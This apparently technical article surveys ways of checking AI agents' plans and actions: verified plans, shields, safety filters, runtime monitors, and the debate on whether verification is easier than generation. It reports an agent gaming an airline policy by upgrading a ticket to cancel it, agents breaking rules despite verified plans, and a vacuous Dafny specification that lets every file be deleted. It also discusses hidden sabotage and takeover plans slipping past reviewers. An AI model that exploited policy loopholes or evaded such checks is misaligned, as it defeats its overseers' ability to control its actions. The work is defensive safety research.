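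The perfect conformance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the monitor blocks any call that would break one of the formulas and the researchers counted violations using the same formulas. They also corrected or added some of the formulas while auditing the results. Task completion is better evidence because the benchmarks' own evaluators determine it. However, with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent over five runs when limited to three retries, against 48.0 per cent for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlap. On Toolathlon, the two Claude models completed more tasks without a safeguard than with Soteria (30 against 19 per cent for Opus), though more than half of those unguarded completions involved a violation.

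Much of the improvement seems to come from having a plan at all. On retail tasks that required a change to an order, Opus without safeguards made the expected kind of change only 57 per cent of the time. In one case, it made 11 calls to look up everything it needed for an exchange, then transferred the customer to a human. With a plan that named the next action, it completed the exchange.

In customer service, Soteria cost more than the bare model because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task cost 80 cents instead of 32 with Opus, and 13 cents instead of 2 with Gemini 3 Flash. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cost less, at 43 cents instead of 97 with Opus. People also spent a few hours per benchmark preparing 24 to 41 formulas.

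### Why verified plans did not stop the violations

To find out which parts of Soteria mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Configuration | Conformance, GPT-5.4-mini | Conformance, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 54% |
| + verification of the plan | 80% | 56% |
| + sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
| + monitor | 100% | 100% |

Verification alone did little to reduce violations. A proof about a plan covers the agent's behaviour only if the agent follows the plan, and Soteria's normal mode doesn't require this. The language model that carries out the task receives the plan as a list of remaining steps but can call any tool. Some plans also went ahead without full verification, but this can't explain most of the remaining violations. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 96 per cent of planning rounds, yet a fifth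 of its tasks still contained a violation until the researchers added the monitor.

It can even be hard to tell whether an agent has followed its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), two people independently judged whether the actions in 100 runs of household tasks preserved the structure of the agent's announced plan. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

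Soteria has a strict mode that permits only the actions the verified plan allows at each point. This makes the proof apply to what the agent does, but blocks harmless departures from the plan. If the customer asks about a second reservation halfway through the cancellation, the agent can't look it up.

The table doesn't show whether the monitor alone would be enough, because the experiment didn't test it without verification. A plan check can verify at least one requirement that a monitor can't check in time. Toolathlon requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent proposes to write, a monitor can't determine whether the reading will follow, but a plan check can establish that every successful path includes it. A verified plan also gives the agent a way to continue when the monitor blocks a call. When the researchers added the monitor, safe success on the airline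 tasks rose from 50 to 60 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38 to 62 per cent for Gemini, so the blocking did not leave the agents stuck.

### Generating plans until one passes

Soteria's retries are an example of generate and test, in which a language model proposes plans and a separate checker rejects them until one passes. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version. Several critics examine each plan. "Hard" critics, such as a simulator, a set of unit tests or VAL, check whether it is correct, and "soft" critics, which may be language models, comment on matters such as style. The model receives the objections and tries again. People help build the critics' world model once for each type of problem, but they don't correct individual plans.

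If the hard critics never accept an incorrect plan, the loop never returns one and can fail only by running out of attempts. Like any such guarantee, this one depends on how accurate the critics' model of the world is.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld problems, in which the task is to restack blocks. GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of a set of problems it had first got wrong, within 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. When the researchers disguised the same puzzle by renaming its actions and objects, it solved only about 10 per cent. The loop can return a good plan only if the model proposes one.

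The feedback mattered less than the checker's ability to recognise a correct plan. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times without telling it what had gone wrong, and used the checker VAL to pick out a correct answer. Success on Blocksworld rose from 40 to 68 per cent, compared with 60 to 87 per cent for various kinds of feedback. Ten more attempts added only 4 points. If every attempt had had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, 15 attempts would have solved 1 − 0.6¹⁵, or more than 99.9 per cent, of the problems, so the model must have failed repeatedly on the same ones.

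### When a model checks its own plans

A separate checker needs a formal model of the task, which often doesn't exist. A language model can check its own plans without one, but the first careful tests of this went badly. In Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 Blocksworld problems on its own, 55 when it criticised and revised its plans, and 88 when VAL checked them instead. As a checker, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans (84 per cent), and 41 per cent of the 92 plans it approved were invalid.

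GPT-4 made the opposite mistake on other problems. Stechly and colleagues also asked it to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. When it checked the answers, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and often ended with worse ones. Its success rate fell from 16 per cent without self-criticism to 2 per cent with it.

Their explanation was that language models retrieve approximate matches from their training data, so checking a plan is no easier for them than writing one. Later results do not support this as a general limit. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used models from October 2024 and raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent without any outside checker. Feedback from VAL would have raised it to 91.5 per cent.

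They achieved this by telling the model to check plans the way VAL does. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, test whether they were met and write out the resulting state. It did this five times for each plan and took a majority vote. On a harder set of problems, the method raised success from about 56 to 79.5 per cent without the voting. When the researchers asked the model only to evaluate the plan by reasoning about it, success was 57.5 per cent, hardly better than with no criticism. The GPT-4 experiments had not prescribed such a procedure, which may partly explain their poor results.

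However, the most common error was still accepting wrong plans. This matters more for safety than for benchmark scores, because a wrong plan that is accepted runs when it could have been rejected and rewritten.

Models have also become much better at writing plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created planning tasks, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional programs, and GPT-3.5 solved none. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent of the problems in an older benchmark, with or without help from a formal planning system. The claim in the title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper, that language models can't plan, is out of date for the strongest models.

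Some models still plan poorly. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that four models mostly ignored preconditions and failed to reach the goal in most tasks, even though the plans were only 2 to 30 actions long. Prompting strategies that cost 20 to 30 times as much did not improve average success. The paper advises developers to use validators that block impossible actions. This is good advice for strong models too, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 of Corrêa's 360 tasks. Once someone has written the rules, checking each step of a plan against them takes far less compute than having a model review the plan.

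### Programs as plans

When an agent writes a script and runs it, the script is the plan. It may contain loops and behave differently for every input, so going through the text once isn't enough to determine what it will do.

Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A clean-up script might pass on ten sample folders and still delete the wrong files in an eleventh that contains a junction. Tests take little effort and use the real program, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

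Static analysis examines the program without running it, and can cover all inputs at once for certain kinds of error. ShellCheck, a free analyser for shell scripts, warns about delete commands that would become dangerous if a variable were empty, as happened in the Mythic Society case. An analyser cannot determine whether the variable will ever be empty, so some of its warnings will be false alarms.

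A proof can cover all inputs and much more complicated properties, but finding one takes work. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in the 1990s that whoever supplies a program should do this work. In their method, proof-carrying code, the computer that will run the program publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may access. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it satisfies the policy. The receiving computer works out from the program what must be true for it to satisfy the policy, then checks that the proof establishes this. The check doesn't require trusting the supplier or knowing how the supplier found the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof still shows that it satisfies the policy.

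This division of labour suits AI agents well because only the small program that checks the finished proof has to be correct. The agent may be unreliable or even hostile, and its search for a proof may be long and full of mistakes.

Until recently, few programs came with proofs because experts had to write them. Language models now do much of this work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs that provably meet them. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, a system for writing mathematical proofs. The rates differ partly because the three sets of tasks were different and Dafny finds more of each proof automatically. On tasks that required only the proof for an existing Dafny program, the best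 result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. These figures are from September 2025 and probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

In VeriGuard, also from 2025, a language model writes a small program that checks whether an agent's proposed actions are allowed. Before the agent starts work, tests and a formal verifier check this program against the safety requirements. The program then checks each action as the agent proposes it. Because the proof doesn't depend on the agent following a plan, VeriGuard avoids the problem that Soteria's verified plans had on their own. Dantas and colleagues classify VeriGuard as theorem proving, which they rate as giving the highest assurance of the methods they reviewed, but they note that it is so far limited to agents that work through code. They also consider the evidence very uncertain for seven of the field's nine main claims,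 each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

A verifier establishes that a program meets its specification, and it will do so for a useless specification as readily as for a good one. Suppose an agent has to write a program that chooses which files to delete from a full disk, and the specification requires every chosen file to have a backup. In Dafny:

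```
method Choose(files: seq<File>) returns (chosen: seq<File>)
  ensures forall f :: f in chosen ==> f.backedUp
{
  chosen := [];
}
```

The line that begins with "ensures" is the specification, and the line between the braces is the whole program, which always chooses an empty list of files. Dafny accepts it because any claim about every file in an empty list is true, including the claim that each one has a backup. The program is safe, but it doesn't free any disk space.

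A contradictory specification is more dangerous. Suppose the user wrote, "When there are less than 10 gigabytes free, delete files with backups until there are more than 50." The first half describes the situation before the program runs and the second half the situation afterwards. A translator that puts both into the precondition produces this:

```
method Choose(files: seq<File>, free: int) returns (chosen: seq<File>)
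  requires free < 10 && free > 50
  ensures forall f :: f in chosen ==> f.backedUp
{
  chosen := files;
}
```

This program selects every file on the disk for deletion, whether or not it has a backup, and Dafny also accepts it. The precondition requires the free space to be both below 10 and above 50 gigabytes, which is impossible, so the proof has no cases to check. Dafny would reject another program that called this one, because the caller could never meet the precondition. But if the agent runs it from a command line, nothing checks the precondition and the files are deleted.

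Simple tests catch both errors. A solver can look for a situation that satisfies the precondition, much as Soteria rejects plans with unreachable states. The checker can also test deliberately bad programs, such as one that deletes nothing and one that deletes everything. If either passes, the specification needs more work.

These tests miss other errors. In one airline run without safeguards, He and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini had upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the airline allows business-class passengers to cancel. They consider this a workaround that the policy does not permit, although the benchmark gave the agent full marks. Their formula for the rule accepts a cancellation if an earlier lookup showed a business-class ticket. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again, confirmed that nobody had flown and then cancelled would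 therefore satisfy both of their cancellation rules. To rule this out, the formula would have to require that the ticket was in business class before the agent changed anything.

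## How much planning the checker itself must do

When an agent plans as it goes, the checker has to judge one action at a time. An action can satisfy every rule when it takes effect but leave the agent in a state where every possible next step breaks a rule. Before approving an action, the checker therefore has to plan ahead itself to establish that the agent could still continue safely.

### The braking example

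A car is travelling at 20 m/s, and its driving software proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. The car would cover

20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 21 m

and reach 22 m/s. If its brakes slow it by 8 m/s², it would then need another

22² / (2 × 8) = 30.25 m

to stop. A checker that predicts only the next second would accept this with a stationary obstacle 22 metres ahead, because the car would still be a metre short of it. A sound check requires 51.25 metres.

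At 22 metres the crash is already unavoidable, since even immediate braking takes 25. The checker's decision matters between 25 and 51.25 metres, where braking now would prevent a crash and accelerating makes one certain. The one-second check accepts the acceleration over that whole range. Predicting further ahead, with full braking after the first second, gives these results:

| Seconds predicted | Shortest distance at which the check accepts the acceleration |
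|---|---|
| 1 | 21 m |
| 2 | 39 m |
| 3 | 49 m |
| 4 or more | 51.25 m |

The distance stops growing once the prediction reaches the point where the car has stopped. A stopped car can stay stopped, so nothing after that needs checking.

Control engineers generalise this with the control invariant set, a set of states in which the system always has at least one permitted action that keeps it inside the set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, explains that safety requires such a set because a system can meet its constraints now and still be unable to avoid violating them later. The methods it compares differ mainly in whether the checker computes the set in advance or searches for a way into it at each step.

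### Shields and safety games

A shield in the strict sense computes the set in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) constructs one by solving a game between the agent and its environment. The environment is everything the agent doesn't control, and it may do anything the world model allows. The agent loses if the game reaches a state that breaks the specification. A state is winning if the agent has a strategy from there that never loses, whatever the environment does.

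The usual way to find the winning states is repeated removal. Let W₀ contain every state that breaks no rule. Each round then keeps only the states from which the agent can be sure of staying in the set:

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s in Wᵢ : for some action, every possible next state is in Wᵢ}.

When a round removes nothing, the remaining states are the winning ones. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is a winning one.

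Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. Once the valve opens or closes, it has to stay that way for three seconds to limit wear. In whole litres and seconds, the removal near the top of the tank works as follows:

1. Remove every state with 98 or more litres in which the valve must stay open for at least one more second, because 2 litres could flow in and none out.
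2. Remove every state with 96 or more litres in which the valve must stay open for two more seconds, because the tank could then enter a state that round 1 removed.
3. Stop. At 94 litres with the valve closed, opening it could lead to a state that round 2 removed, but the agent can simply leave it closed.

The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, well before an alarm at the rim would go off. The whole game has 602 states.

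Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks no more actions than necessary. For every blocked action, there is some environment consistent with the model in which the agent would risk a violation whatever it did afterwards. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

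The main drawback of computing a shield in advance is the amount of computation. It grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe states and actions, as Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. While the agent is running, their alternative computes the probability of a violation within the next k steps for each action available at the agent's next decision. It then blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one. The agent always has an action left to take, but if every action is dangerous, the shield will allow a dangerous one. The agent may also reach a state with no good options if the danger was more than k steps ahead. It must be able to wait if the calculation takes too long.

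Könighofer and colleagues tested their shield on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Agents performed better during training when they had a shield, but in most experiments they learned less safe behavior than agents trained without one. An operator who trains an agent with a shield should therefore keep it in place after training.

Repeated removal also requires knowing what each action can lead to. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from recorded transitions. Its method keeps a state if some strategy starting there would stay in the current set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For any set chosen beforehand, the method guarantees with a stated confidence that the estimate is conservative. The guarantee does not automatically cover the set that remains when removal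 stops, because the same data helped select it.

Sometimes a formula can replace the list of states. For the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the speed, and define

b(d, v) = d − v² / 16.

The car can stop in time exactly when b is at least 0. A checker that predicts only one second ahead is now sound if it tests b after the action and not just d, because accelerating turns b into d − 51.25. Control engineers call a formula like b a control barrier function. The planning was already done when the braking distance was derived. As Schoellig and colleagues note, these functions take little computation to use but are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems, and they usually cover only some of the safe states.

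### Model predictive shielding

A checker can avoid computing the whole set if it has a fallback to test. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), the checker simulates the proposed action and then simulates the fallback from the state that results:

```
to act in state x:
    a    = the action the agent proposes
    next = the predicted state after a
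    if recoverable(next): carry out a
    else: carry out the fallback's action for x

recoverable(x):
    repeat N times:
        if x is a known safe resting state: return yes
        if x breaks a rule: return no
        x = the predicted state after one step of the fallback
    return no
```

From a recoverable state, the agent either takes the proposed action, if that leads to another recoverable state, or takes one step along a fallback that leads to a resting state. Either way, the next state is recoverable, so by induction an agent that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one, as long as the model is exact.

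Here is the algorithm at work on a car whose software always proposes to accelerate, with an obstacle 61 metres ahead and full braking as the fallback:

| Second | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed if the car accelerates | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 m | 20 m/s | 51.25 m | Accelerates |
| 2 | 40 m | 22 m/s | 59 m | Brakes |
| 3 | 22 m | 14 m/s | 31 m | Brakes |
| 4 | 12 m | 6 m/s | 11 m | Accelerates |
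| 5 | 5 m | 8 m/s | 15.25 m | Brakes |

The car stops one metre short of the obstacle. The ride is safe but unpleasant, and the car never gets past.

Each check takes time proportional to N, because it covers only the present state. If the checker runs out of time, it can safely answer "no". Bastani uses reinforcement learning to train the part of the fallback that steers towards a resting state. This part needs no proof that it works, because any failure will show up in the simulation, so a proof is needed only for the behaviour near the resting states.

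He tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the agent kept the pole up without the shield, and adding the shield reduced the distance it covered. When the runs lasted 1,000 steps, the unshielded agent spent almost none of its time in safe states, while the shielded one was always safe. A version that could only balance on the spot, with no trained recovery, was equally safe but hardly moved.

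If the outcome of an action is partly random, one simulation isn't enough. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate the fallback many times and draw a box around the states it reaches at each step. They approve an action only if all the boxes are inside the safe region and the last is inside a region where a simple controller can hold the system steady. This gives a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, the fallback succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε.

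### Predictive safety filters

A fixed fallback makes the checker cautious. If the lane beside the car is free, the car could steer round the obstacle, but a checker that considers only braking will still block the acceleration at 40 metres. A predictive safety filter searches for a fallback at each step. It solves an optimisation problem over the next T control inputs u₀, …, u_T₋₁:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖²

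on condition that the predicted states obey every constraint and the last one is inside a small set known to be safe. If any safe plan begins with the proposed input, the filter passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that leaves a safe plan.

The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) also stores each plan it finds. If it can't find a new one at the next step, the system follows the stored plan into the safe set. To allow for an imperfect model, the filter keeps the predicted path away from the limits by a margin that grows with each step along the path. But Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the assumed model can still make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation that guides the system back to where the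 filter works. This optimisation always has a solution because it tolerates some violation of the constraints.

Searching takes more computation than simulating. For linear systems with simple constraints, the search is a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, but for nonlinear systems it can be much harder. The benefit is that a checker that plans well blocks fewer acceptable actions. Weak planning causes more of these false alarms, but it doesn't cause misses if the model is right and the checker blocks whenever it finds no safe continuation.

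### What the caution costs

Frequent false alarms can prevent an agent from finishing its task or learning how to. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) define recovery regret as the expected gap between the best return available when the fallback takes over and the return after taking the fallback's action. To reduce it, they replace the fallback's action with the first step of a short plan that makes progress on the task and passes only through states from which the fallback can recover. If the planner finds no such plan, the fallback takes over.

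The comparison covered eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles. The plain shield intervened about 90 times per run on average and the planning shield about 21 times, 76 per cent less often. In the hardest task, where the agent had to pass through gaps in two thick rotating walls, the planning shield raised the average return from −0.9 to 13.0 with one type of vehicle and from 8.5 to 13.0 with the other. In the easiest task, the two shields' returns were almost identical. Agents trained with three methods that penalised or limited violations, but had no shield, earned negative returns on all eight tasks, having mostly learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles.

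Planning each recovery took 0.4 seconds, in which the car in the braking example would travel almost nine metres. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to shorten the planning time considerably, but the computation needed for a full search grows exponentially with the number of steps. They planned five steps ahead and found that planning only one step ahead didn't work. The method also needs an exact, deterministic model.

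Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, built a checker with a planner but no list of forbidden states. It approves an action only if the planner finds a way back to the state before it. The method assumes that damage is always permanent, so a state the agent can return from can't be a damaged one. In simulations of a robot among obstacles, with up to three million checks, the checker disagreed with the true safety rule 264,064 times when the planned return had to end very close to the earlier state, and 27,974 times with a looser tolerance. All the disagreements were false alarms. The assumption is much less plausible for software agents. An agent could publish a confidential file and then take it down, returning the server to its earlier state, but the file would no longer be secret.

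### What complexity theory implies

Complexity theory describes how the work of checking grows with the size of the problem. Validating a fixed plan in a deterministic domain is easy because one pass through the plan is enough.

Finding a plan can be far harder. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. This is partly because the shortest plan can be enormous. An agent that has to count in binary through every setting of 20 switches needs about a million steps. Deciding whether an agent can get from its next state to a known safe one without breaking a rule is the same kind of problem.

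Uncertainty makes even a fixed plan hard to check. If 30 yes-or-no facts about the starting state are unknown, there are about a billion possible starts. A single start from which the plan fails is enough to reject it, and a checker who is told that start can confirm the failure by going through the plan once. Showing that the plan never fails may require checking every start. Computing the probability of success is at least as hard, because the checker has to weigh all the good and bad cases. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) analyses that problem.

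Planning is harder when the environment can respond to each action like an opponent. Jussi Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) proves that deciding whether a reliable strategy exists takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the agent always observes the full state. If the agent observes only part of the state, the time can be doubly exponential.

| What the checker receives | Work in the worst case | What a checker weaker than the planner can do |
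|---|---|---|
| A fixed plan, all facts known | One pass | Check it completely |
| A fixed plan, some facts unknown | One pass for every combination of unknown facts | Confirm a failure that someone points out, but not always rule out others |
| A single action | A search for a safe continuation | Approve the action if it finds one, and block some acceptable actions |
| A single action against an opponent | A search for a strategy that covers every response | Approve the action if a simple strategy works, and block many acceptable actions |

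These are worst cases, and particular problems can be much easier. The braking formula solves the car's problem in one line.

### Is checking easier than generating?

People who hope to supervise very capable AI often assume that checking work is easier than producing it, though prominent critics disagree. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei illustrates the assumption with sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

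In *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be catastrophic, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that people could not tell from inspecting a superhuman system's output whether its consequences would be good, because the output would act through a world they only partly understand. He also thinks it would not help to accept only plans whose effects people fully understand, because such plans would be too weak to stop other developers from building dangerous AI.

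John Wentworth gives a formal example of checking being harder than generating in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. He argues that people believe checking is easier because they think of problems selected for having solutions that are easy to check.

Paul Christiano replied that this only shows that borderline cases are hard. Someone who wants a program that halts can ask for one that obviously does, and reject anything else. Wentworth answered that an adversary changes this, because the checker must then handle every possible input, including ones designed to fool it. How far each is right depends on what the checker has to examine.

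Proofs support Christiano's view. A commenter in the same discussion observed that no general procedure can decide whether a program computes a given function, but it is easy to check whether a text proves that it does. Whoever writes the proof can be far more capable than the checker, as with proof-carrying code, though the proof may still establish the wrong property.

Wentworth and Christiano are each partly right about checking code for hidden flaws. Wentworth says that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Christiano agrees about arbitrary software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But he expects AI systems to do much of the searching, after which a person can confirm what they find. The alignment researcher Jan Leike likewise argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that deciding whether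 a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. Christiano looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once someone had pointed them out. Wentworth objected that nobody would notice the examples that fooled everyone. Christiano replied that anyone who claims to have found a software vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack.

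That answer works for claims that a flaw exists. Approval at a gate requires evidence that there is no flaw, and when a search finds nothing, that evidence is only as good as the search. Christiano considers a meaningful chance of catching sabotage sufficient for delegating work to AI. If a reviewer has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of 20 is 88 per cent. This is useful when the damage from earlier attempts can be repaired, but the reviewer would still miss a single irreversible act of sabotage 90 per cent of the time.

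Long-term plans are the strongest case for Yudkowsky and Wentworth's view. Nobody can settle a disagreement about a ten-year plan by running it first. A critic can point out how the plan might fail, but people may disagree about whether that failure would happen because they lack an adequate world model. Another commenter compared checking a plan for a hidden message to ruling out every bad start, and compared checking whether some actions are the first half of a takeover to solving a PSPACE problem.

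The main question is whether people can check the plans they need. In software, they can check a growing share, judging by how often language models now write programs together with proofs. They have no comparable way to check plans that depend on how governments and markets will react over many years.

### Making the planner supply the evidence

Christiano's advice to send back whatever is too hard to check can serve as a rule for gates. The agent has to submit evidence with each action, and the gate blocks the action if the evidence is missing or too complicated to check. For a program, the evidence can be a proof, as in proof-carrying code. For a single action, it can be a fallback plan that leads from the predicted next state to a known safe state. The agent searches for the fallback plan, and the checker only has to simulate the action and then the plan, which takes a single pass in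 a deterministic domain.

In the disk-space case, the agent would submit its delete command with the commands for restoring the directory from the backup server. The checker would run both in a copy of the file system and compare the restored files with the originals. If there were no backup, the agent would have to make one first.

The same rule helps the agent that must stop a database before deleting a directory. If the agent has to submit a working restart procedure before the shutdown, the gate can use it to restart the database when it blocks the deletion. Doing nothing is a natural fallback for many robots, but software in the middle of a change often needs a fallback that takes some action.

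The checker can safely evaluate a fallback from an untrusted source only if the world model is accurate. If the model treated junctions as ordinary folders, the checker would accept a fallback that restores only the test copy.

Some evidence is too long to check in one pass. A fallback plan against an opponent must answer every possible response, and a full list of answers can be exponentially long. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that a weak checker can in principle verify any answer to a PSPACE problem, with a tiny chance of error, by asking a powerful prover a series of partly random questions. But the checker needs an exact mathematical statement of the problem, which is available for a puzzle or a circuit but not for how a market will react.

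Some harmless actions have no fallback. Nobody can unsend an e-mail, so a gate that required a fallback for every action would block every message. For such actions, the agent needs evidence that the action itself is acceptable, such as the user's approval of the exact text and recipients.

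## Monitoring each step while the plan runs

Approving a plan in advance gives little assurance if the agent departs from the plan, the world model was wrong, or something relevant changes before the agent acts. Earlier sections gave examples of the first two problems. Agents with verified plans still broke the airline's rules until Soteria added a monitor, and the coding agent on the Windows machine mistook junctions for ordinary folders. The third problem can arise even when the agent follows the plan exactly and the model was right when the plan was checked.

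### When the world changes after the check

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a train ticket if it costs less than £100. The page shows £95, but during the few seconds the agent takes to decide to buy, the page refreshes and the price rises to £120. The "Buy" button is still in the same place, so the agent clicks it and pays more than the user allowed.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that use a web browser. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks at it, s₂ the state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the button or value that action a refers to in state s. The problem occurs when

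s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

An attacker can cause such a change, but it also happens on ordinary websites. On the Forbes home page, an advertisement that loads late can cover the spot an agent is about to click. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents and found that the problem was widespread.

Operating systems have had the same problem with files for decades, and they have two remedies. One is to combine the check and the action into a single operation. The agent could send an order with a maximum price, so that the shop's server refuses it if the ticket costs more. The other is to refer to the object itself rather than to a name that may later refer to something else. In the disk-space case, the agent could move the directory to a place where no other program can write, then compare it with the backup and delete it there.

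Web pages rarely offer either option, because a visitor can't freeze a page while thinking. Jiang and colleagues instead record every change to the page while the agent plans, inspect the record just before the agent acts, and abort if a change could affect the action. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies a similar check to payments that a person has approved. When the browser sends the request, the system compares the recipient and amount with the approved values and aborts if they differ, regardless of when or how the page altered them.

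*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined by hand 66 realistic tasks for agents that call tools. In 56 of them, the agent read something, such as a calendar, and later acted on the assumption that it had not changed. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected only 25 per cent of the vulnerable tasks. It had information about what the tools did but not about the user's request, which often determines whether a pair is risky.

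Fusing two tools into one worked better, cutting the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the language model no longer had to process the first result before making the second call. This also means the model can't change course between the two steps, so the fused tool has to check the condition itself, as in "delete if the copies match".

### A monitor as a small machine

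Many rules for agents concern the order of tool calls. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) observes that a single call rarely violates a rule on its own, so safeguards that judge each call separately miss some attacks. A monitor for ordering rules has to keep some record of earlier calls, but usually very little.

Take the airline's rule that an agent may not cancel a reservation before a successful flown-status check, meaning one that returns "not flown". For one reservation, a monitor with three states is enough:

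| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | A check returns "not flown" | Cleared |
| Unchecked | The agent cancels | Violated |
| Unchecked | Anything else | Unchecked |
| Cleared | Anything | Cleared |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

The monitor starts in the state "unchecked". Here it follows one good run and one bad one:

| Step | Good run | State | Bad run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
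| 1 | Look up the reservation | Unchecked | Look up the reservation | Unchecked |
| 2 | Check flown status: "not flown" | Cleared | Calculate hours since booking | Unchecked |
| 3 | Cancel | Cleared | Cancel | Violated |

A monitor that only reads a log reports the violation after the airline has cancelled the reservation. To prevent the violation, the monitor has to receive each call before it runs. It then computes that cancelling would move it to the "violated" state, blocks the call and stays in "unchecked", so the agent can still run the missing check.

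This machine needs a separate copy for each reservation, since a check on one must not clear another. The rule also sets no time limit on a check. If the agent checks in the morning and cancels in the evening, the monitor still shows "cleared", even though the passenger may have flown in between. A better rule would require a check in the minute before the cancellation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes meeting both needs with MonPoly, an existing tool that monitors rules about particular data items and time limits without new code for each application.

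Even this logic cannot express some rules. For example, whether a file lies inside a shared folder can depend on a chain of nested folders of any length, and the chain may change during the run. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* therefore adds a separate monitor that keeps a map of what contains what.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

The three states of the cancellation monitor correspond to the three verdicts that are standard in runtime verification, the study of monitors. For a requirement φ and the events so far, the verdict is

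- satisfied, if every possible continuation satisfies φ,
- violated, if no possible continuation satisfies φ,
- undecided, in all other cases.

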